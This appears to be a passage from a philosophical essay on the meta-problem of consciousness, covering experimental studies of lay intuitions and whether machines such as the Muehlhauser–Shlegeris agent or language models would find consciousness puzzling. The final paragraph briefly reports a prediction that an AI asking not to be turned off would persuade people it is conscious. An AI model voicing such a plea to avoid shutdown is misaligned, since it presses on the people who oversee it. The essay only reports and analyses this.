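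The results count more strongly against the claim that a good majority of people have the intuitions. Depending on the wording, about a fifth to just over half of participants rejected a reductive claim about pain, some only because they doubted the science. Some of those who accepted the claim may have had a contrary intuition and overridden it, which a rating of agreement would not detect, but Díaz found no sign of this in most people.

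One result from the last study favours Chalmers. On a 7-point scale, people leaned slightly towards agreeing that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (4.24) and also that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain (4.33). The answers were negatively correlated, so most people were not simply contradicting themselves, but the averages suggest that mentioning what pain is like brings out more doubt. This would be expected if "the properties of pain" can also be read functionally. Díaz thinks this reading unlikely, because people answered similarly when he asked about "the feeling of pain".

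### Whether the word "zombie" creates the intuition

Unlike the robot and pain studies, *Zombie Intuitions* (Fischer and Sytsma 2021) addresses the thought experiment that many philosophers associate most closely with the hard problem. Fischer and Sytsma argue that the word "zombie" itself helps make a physical duplicate without consciousness seem conceivable. When people meet a word with several related meanings, the features of its most common meaning come to mind even where the context rules them out. In a random sample from a large corpus of American English, over 80% of uses of "zombie" referred to the film monster. People's stereotype of this monster includes a rotting body and attacks on humans, and they also think of it as dead inside.

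A philosopher's zombie has a normal body and behaves normally, so readers have to suppress most of the zombie stereotype and keep only the lack of consciousness. Fischer and Sytsma argue that people can't do this completely, because features that usually occur together reinforce one another. Readers may therefore imagine something that isn't quite a physical duplicate, and then find it easy to believe that it has no experiences.

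A preliminary study showed that lay people could not competently answer direct questions about conceivability. For the main experiment, Fischer and Sytsma adapted a test outlined by Chalmers, in which people imagine a situation, suppose that it is actual, and judge whether a statement is true in it. Some participants read about a "zombie" and others about a "duplicate", and both descriptions said that all is "dark inside". Those who read "zombie" said much more often that the being lacked consciousness. Among those who read the neutral word "duplicate", only a small minority found such a being conceivable. By contrast, about 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey Chalmers cites called zombies conceivable, though they were asked directly.

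Chalmers finds the difference between the two words unsurprising, because each use of "zombie" repeats the stipulation that the being lacks consciousness. He counts about five reinforcements of that stipulation in the "zombie" version and one brief mention in the other. Similar arguments had also circulated for years under labels such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and were apparently no less persuasive. His main objection is that participants in effect judged whether a duplicate would be conscious, not whether a duplicate without consciousness is conceivable.

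Other commentators gave the result more weight. Frankish (2022) took it as evidence that irrelevant features of language can sway judgments about thought experiments. He compared the philosophical zombie with the film zombie, which seems to have the functions of life but to lack some animating essence. He suggested that the theory of consciousness behind the philosophical zombie may be no better than the theory of life behind the film zombie. Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, separated the study's claim about the bias from its claim that most participants could not conceive of an unconscious duplicate. Chalmers's point about repetition mainly affects the claim about bias, because the low figure for "duplicate" still needs explaining even if the difference between the words is trivial.

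Fischer and Sytsma hold that their account of the bias justifies discarding the answers people gave after reading "zombie". They replied to the commentaries in "The challenge and art of examining conceivability intuitions". According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"*, the exchange dealt among other things with shallow processing, in which readers fail to combine information from different parts of a description. A participant who passes over the words "dark inside" will imagine an ordinary duplicate and call it conscious, which is not evidence about conceivability, but one who takes in those words and still cannot imagine the case is a counterexample to the zombie intuition. Unless the experimenters can tell these participants apart, the low figure is only weak evidence that lay people lack the intuition.

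### Evidence from many countries

In *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, Sytsma and Snater report a study with a much more varied sample. They recruited 886 people from over 100 countries through online advertisements for a free personality test, and about 90% had no training in philosophy. Participants imagined that scientists had made either a molecule-by-molecule copy of them or an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain. They then rated what the copy would be capable of on a scale from 1 to 7. For the physical copy, participants were told that the scientists could not duplicate a non-physical soul or mind, if there was one.

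Someone who thinks that consciousness belongs to a non-physical soul should deny that the physical copy is conscious. On average, participants leaned towards saying that the copy would be conscious (4.79), and they answered almost the same about the android (4.70). This counts against the idea that most people attribute consciousness to a soul. It is weaker evidence against the metaphysical intuition in general, because a dualist like Chalmers also expects a physical duplicate to be conscious. Participants also disagreed widely about the copy, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

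People were again more confident that the android would see colours (5.61) than that it would feel pain (4.25). The gap was smaller for the physical copy (5.66 and 4.88). North Americans differed significantly from everyone else on only a few of the 25 questions, mostly about the android. Participants came from many countries, but the sample does not represent any of them, since the advertisements and questions were all in English and the average age was 25. Because the study used only English, the results also do not answer Wierzbicka's objection that English words may impose English categories.

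Research on a related question suggests that some intuitions about the mind are more universal. Chalmers cites a study by Chudek and colleagues (2013) of intuitions about selves moving between bodies. He reads their cross-cultural results as evidence that people find a kind of dualism natural and do not simply learn it from their culture. But someone who can imagine waking up in another body may still see nothing puzzling about how a brain produces pain, so the study only indirectly supports the claim that problem intuitions are universal.

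Ozdemir thinks the experimental evidence is strong enough to conclude that these intuitions are not widespread. Wyrwa thinks it does not even settle whether ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. In the 16 papers he compares, no experiment covered all the kinds of state that philosophers call phenomenal, which include emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self. Seeing red and feeling pain also have other things in common, such as being automatic and useful for survival, so people's answers about the two may not depend on consciousness. Wyrwa's criticism applies most strongly to the robot studies. It applies less to Díaz's, which tested intuitions about one kind of experience, because Chalmers says that one kind is enough.

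In 2018, Chalmers predicted that knowledge intuitions would be more widespread than intuitions about what is conceivable, and explanatory intuitions more widespread than metaphysical ones. He thought intuitions about Mary and about swapped colours might be particularly robust. The low figure for unconscious duplicates is compatible with these predictions. Díaz's results are mixed. When he prompted participants, more of them doubted that brain activity explains pain than doubted that it is pain, but this was not the case in his first two studies. None of the experiments on robots, pain or duplicates tested the intuitions Chalmers expected to be strongest. Someone who accepts that pain is just neural activity may still think that a person who has never felt pain could not learn what it is like from a textbook.

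## Would an artificial system find consciousness puzzling?

The 2020 article is about people, and Chalmers does not mention machines in its abstract. His claims about machines come mainly from texts he wrote between 1987 and 2019, and they became more cautious over time. They are still relevant to whether the problem is universal. If a self-model is enough to make a system find consciousness puzzling, an artificial system with the right self-model should find it puzzling, even if it has never encountered Descartes or the English word "consciousness".

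### From puzzled machines to conscious machines

Chalmers wrote "Consciousness: The First-Person and Third-Person Views" in late 1987, as a graduate student in mathematics at Oxford. On his page of *very old papers*, he says that it contains "a (sort of) argument against the possibility of zombies". In a note to the 2018 article, Chalmers gives the argument in outline:

1. Almost any intelligent machine would call itself conscious and find its own consciousness puzzling.
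2. Therefore, any convincing theory of consciousness must grant consciousness to machines.

This needs a further premise, because a machine might call itself conscious and be wrong. Chalmers, in *Consciousness and Cognition*, the unpublished paper he wrote at Indiana in 1990, defends a premise that could fill the gap. He calls it the Coherence Test. A completed theory of mind must explain why we are conscious, explain why we claim to be conscious, and show that the two explanations fit together. The meta-problem challenge later developed from this test. In 1990 Chalmers used it against theories that tie consciousness to the biochemistry of the brain:

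1. Claims about consciousness are human behaviour, so they have a physical explanation.
2. The right explanation is functional. People make these claims because of how the parts of their brains affect one another, whatever those parts are made of.
3. A system with the same organisation in another material, such as silicon, would therefore make the same claims.
4. If consciousness depended on the material, it would have no bearing on why anyone claims to be conscious, and our claims would be true only by coincidence.
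5. A theory with this consequence fails the Coherence Test. It is therefore implausible that the silicon system would lack consciousness.

Chalmers grants that nobody can prove a correct theory must pass the test. But he thinks if our claims about consciousness were true only by coincidence, it would probably be better to give up realism and call subjective experience an illusion.

The conclusion is compatible with Chalmers's better-known view that zombies are conceivable. Even in 1990 he allowed that zombies might be logically possible and denied only that they could plausibly exist in the actual world. The conclusion also does not guarantee that a digital computer could be conscious. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, for example, held that the relevant brain functions are inherently analog. If so, a program might not reproduce them. Chalmers thought this unlikely but did not rule it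 out.

The 1990 argument is also narrower than the 1987 conclusion. It covers systems that share the functional organisation behind human claims about consciousness, while the 1987 conclusion covers "almost any intelligent machine", including many that are organised quite differently. Chalmers suggests in a footnote that any system with perception (in a purely functional sense) and sophisticated language might profess to be perplexed by its own perception. He imagines one computer that knows it is a collection of digital circuits but can't explain its strange feeling of having thoughts, and another that is inclined towards dualism. But if their perplexity came from a mechanism unlike ours, the Coherence Test would not show that they were conscious, because it concerns how our own claims are explained.

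### Two objections to the inference

An illusionist can accept that people and puzzled machines are alike and conclude that neither is phenomenally conscious. Chalmers himself raised a version of this debunking argument in 1990. The argument is especially vivid for a machine, because its engineers could in principle trace an expression of puzzlement back through the program without having to mention experience. An illusionist thinks the same is true of people, whose brains are just harder to trace.

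In the human case, Chalmers answers that the evidence against illusionism is the pain itself, not people's conviction that they feel it. An observer has no such evidence about a machine, only its reports and the processes behind them, which an illusionist can predict as well as a realist can. Someone may therefore be justified in rejecting illusionism about their own pain but have no comparable reason to believe a machine that reports pain.

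The neuroscientist Michael Graziano also treats people and machines alike. In his 2019 commentary "We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious", he argues that the brain is a biological information-processing machine whose claims to be conscious rest on computations. The machine can't discover this by introspection, because introspecting consists in assessing its own internal data. According to his attention schema theory, these data include a model of attention. Attention is a complicated relation between a brain and the things it is processing, but the model represents it as a simple one, awareness.

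A machine with a model of its own attention might well claim to be aware of a red square, but it might not find that awareness puzzling. In 2018 Chalmers complained that Graziano described the model as presenting awareness as "ethereal" but did not really explain why a model of attention should do this. Chalmers also doubts that we are modelling attention. People at first find the idea of unconscious perception strange, which suggests to him that their model of awareness covers everything they perceive, whether or not they attend to it.

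The other objection is that the same reports could occur without experience. If consciousness is essentially biological, a silicon duplicate of a person would make the same problem reports, but something non-biological would cause them. A biological theorist could say that consciousness causes the reports in people but is not necessary for them. Human reports would then be no coincidence even though the duplicate's were false, so step 4 of the 1990 argument would fail.

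In 1990 Chalmers rejected a similar reply from the philosopher Ned Block. He argued that the functional account was meant to include our claims about consciousness, so anything independent of that account couldn't affect those claims. By 2018 he was more receptive and suggested the biological reply himself, though he thought it had problems. He was also attracted to the related view that consciousness carries out the processes that generate our intuitions. But if something else could have carried out those processes, this view leaves open what carries them out in a machine.

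Chalmers discusses a proposal by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, who holds that experiences are by nature causal powers. On a strong version of her view, only an experience could play certain causal roles. If those roles were needed to produce problem reports, any machine that produced the reports through those roles would be conscious. The inference from puzzlement to consciousness would then be sound, but it would rest on a contested theory of what experiences are, and the machine's reports would be little evidence for that theory.

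### Natural but not inevitable

The first premise of the 1987 argument, that almost any intelligent machine would be puzzled, also became weaker. In 2018 Chalmers rejected as "clearly false" the suggestion that self-models inevitably produce problem intuitions. People are not puzzled by their own beliefs, so a machine could presumably represent its own states without being puzzled by any of them. He was also sceptical of Molyneux's (2012) argument that a robot would inevitably have problem intuitions because it would fall into a regress when it tried to identify its subjective states with objective ones.

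In *The Language of Mind*, a talk published by Edge, Chalmers (2019) describes how an artificial system might come to find consciousness puzzling. A system that models only the world around it may need words for mental states to describe other people, and perhaps itself as seen from outside. If it also has an introspective self-model, it can register that someone has put it into a state it calls pain. Chalmers suspects that such a system will naturally model itself as conscious. It may then find this hard to reconcile with what it knows about its underlying mechanisms.

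Chalmers thinks this last step would be "very natural" for an AI but doesn't call it inevitable, partly because plenty of humans don't make such reports. If he claimed that a certain kind of self-model guaranteed puzzlement, critics could point to people who have that self-model and aren't puzzled. The weaker claim that it tends to produce puzzlement allows for exceptions among both people and machines.

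In the discussion after the talk, the speakers considered how much self-monitoring a system would need. A car's low-battery warning indicates an internal state, but nobody thinks the car is aware of feeling low. The psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that almost anything complex regulates itself. Chalmers answered that mental vocabulary would probably have to be embedded in a larger system that believes, desires, values, pursues goals and perceives, as it is in humans. This condition is stricter than the one in his 1990 footnote, which mentioned only perception and language.

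Gopnik also described research on children that shows how much a self-model can leave out. John Flavell and others asked children whether anything was happening in the mind of someone who was just looking at a wall. Children did not say yes until they were about eight or nine. In another task, a bell rang every minute and then failed to ring. When asked what they had just been thinking about, the children said "nothing" and denied thinking about the bell. They were presumably conscious throughout, so a conscious machine with an equally sparse self-model might also report nothing of interest.

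Puzzlement is at most a sufficient sign of consciousness, not a necessary one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Chalmers whether his standard was too demanding, since a dog can't report on its consciousness. Chalmers agreed that nobody should treat reports as necessary. He added that children probably have intuitions about specific states, such as pain and seeing colours, well before they have any about consciousness in general. The same might be true of machines, so an experimenter who waits for a system to raise the mind-body problem could miss earlier, simpler puzzlement about one of its states.

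### The agent built by Muehlhauser and Shlegeris

Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris tried to produce puzzlement about consciousness in a small software agent, which Muehlhauser described in 2017. Chalmers said in 2018 and again in 2019 that it was the only work of this kind he knew of. The agent is built on a theorem prover, a tool that derives conclusions from axioms by logic. Muehlhauser and Shlegeris gave the agent a few axioms about its perception of colour and its own processes, based on principles they attributed to Chalmers's early work and to a 2016 paper by Kammerer.

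As Chalmers describes it, the agent can report that something is a particular shade of red. It can also represent that such judgments are sometimes wrong, and report that it is representing that shade, a report that could be true even if nothing red is there. From its axioms it then derives something like puzzlement about how its experience of the redness could be the same thing as the underlying circuit.

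These outputs roughly match a human train of thought. A person who learns that a tomato looked red only because of the lighting can withdraw the claim that it was red and still insist that it looked red. If someone then tells her that its looking red was a pattern of activity in her brain, she may find this hard to believe. The agent produces reports with a similar structure from a few explicit principles, none of which requires the program to be conscious. This is a small piece of evidence that problem reports can be explained in topic-neutral terms.

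The agent is much weaker evidence about how other machines would behave. Its designers chose the axioms because they expected them to lead to such reports, whereas Chalmers proposed that the reports would be a side effect of a self-model built for practical purposes, such as tracking one's own perceptions. A better test would be to build a robot that needs a self-model to act well, and see whether it has trouble identifying its perceptual states with its circuits.

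Chalmers does not claim that the agent replicates "anything like the mechanisms of human consciousness and our introspective access to it". People can introspect pains, emotions, mental images and much else, and their judgments about these states influence what they want and do. The agent's few axioms about colour capture very little of this. He sees the agent as the start of a research programme to build increasingly sophisticated systems that reproduce human reports more fully and accurately. If one did so using well-motivated mechanisms, those mechanisms would be a candidate solution to the meta-problem.

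### When a problem report would be evidence

Chalmers said in 2019 that machine consciousness is difficult to research because there is no agreed starting point. Neuroscientists can begin with people they know to be conscious and look for the brain processes involved, but AI researchers have no system they know to be conscious. He therefore suggested that expressing puzzlement about consciousness could be a criterion for it. If an AI said it knew it was just silicon circuits but felt like much more from the first-person perspective, researchers might be "onto something".

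Chalmers added that the result would not be very exciting if someone had programmed the machine to imitate superficial human behaviour. He thought it would be much more interesting if researchers worked out which mechanisms produce humans' reports about consciousness, built them into an AI, and found that it came to regard itself as conscious and was puzzled by this.

Two systems could both output the sentence "I can't see how my experience of red could be a physical process". The first is a language model trained on a large body of human writing, including philosophy papers, novels and online arguments about consciousness. The second is an agent that has never had access to such writing and derives the sentence from a model of its own perception.

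The language model's sentence can easily be explained without any experience of red, because people write such sentences and the model has learned to produce text like theirs. A report is evidence of consciousness only to the extent that a conscious system would be more likely to make it than an unconscious one. A model trained on human text would probably produce the sentence in the right context whether or not it was conscious, so the sentence is very weak evidence. It does not follow that the model is unconscious, or even that it has no self-model. Training on human text could give a system both the words and some internal representation of its own states. To find out whether such a representation contributes to the report, researchers would have to examine how the system produces the report, for example by changing the representation and checking whether the report changes.

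The second agent can't be repeating human philosophers, so its sentence is better evidence that self-models produce puzzlement. It would also show that the puzzle can arise without a particular cultural tradition, which bears on the dispute about universality. However, an agent without access to human writing about consciousness may also lack words for it, and researchers who teach it those words could teach it the puzzle too. They could avoid this by looking for the topic-neutral form of the judgment. For instance, the agent might represent some of its states as known directly and fail to derive facts about them from a full description of its circuits.

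Even then, the agent's puzzlement would be evidence of consciousness only under a further assumption. A realist who thinks that consciousness is closely tied to the mechanisms behind our reports has some reason to think that an agent with the same mechanisms is conscious. An illusionist or a biological theorist would expect the same puzzlement in an agent with no phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers made a related point in 1990 about Martians who are functionally identical to us but have different bodies. The philosopher Terence Horgan had suggested that we might find out whether they have experiences by seeing whether they are puzzled as we are. Chalmers replied that their functional organisation guarantees they would be, so we would learn nothing new by observing it.

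Several researchers have proposed tests for machine consciousness based on what machines report about it. Chalmers lists Aaron Sloman's test for "robot philosophers" (2007), Victor Argonov's "non-Turing test" (2014) and the "artificial consciousness test" of Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner (2017). The rough idea is that if a machine behaves as if it is puzzled about consciousness, we have reason to think it is conscious. Chalmers warns that the Muehlhauser and Shlegeris agent reproduces some features of human reports but is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. If more developed systems follow the same pattern, he writes, "we should probably be cautious about this sort of test".

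The warning is strongest for tests that look only at a machine's outputs. A defender could require a richer set of reports, including ones the designers did not anticipate, and evidence of how the machine arrived at them. These requirements would exclude simple imitation and programs with a few chosen axioms. They would not settle whether the remaining systems were conscious, for the same reason that the Martians' puzzlement would not settle whether the Martians were.

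People may become convinced that machines are conscious long before anyone resolves the question. In the 2019 discussion, Chalmers predicted that few people would regard an AI as conscious just because it could see and talk about what it saw. He expected an AI to persuade more people if it asked not to be turned off, "even for a little while", or was puzzled about how a mere mechanism could experience itself as it did. This was a sociological prediction, not a claim about which AIs are conscious. A language model can learn both kinds of statement from human writing, so the statements he expected to be most persuasive could be imitation.
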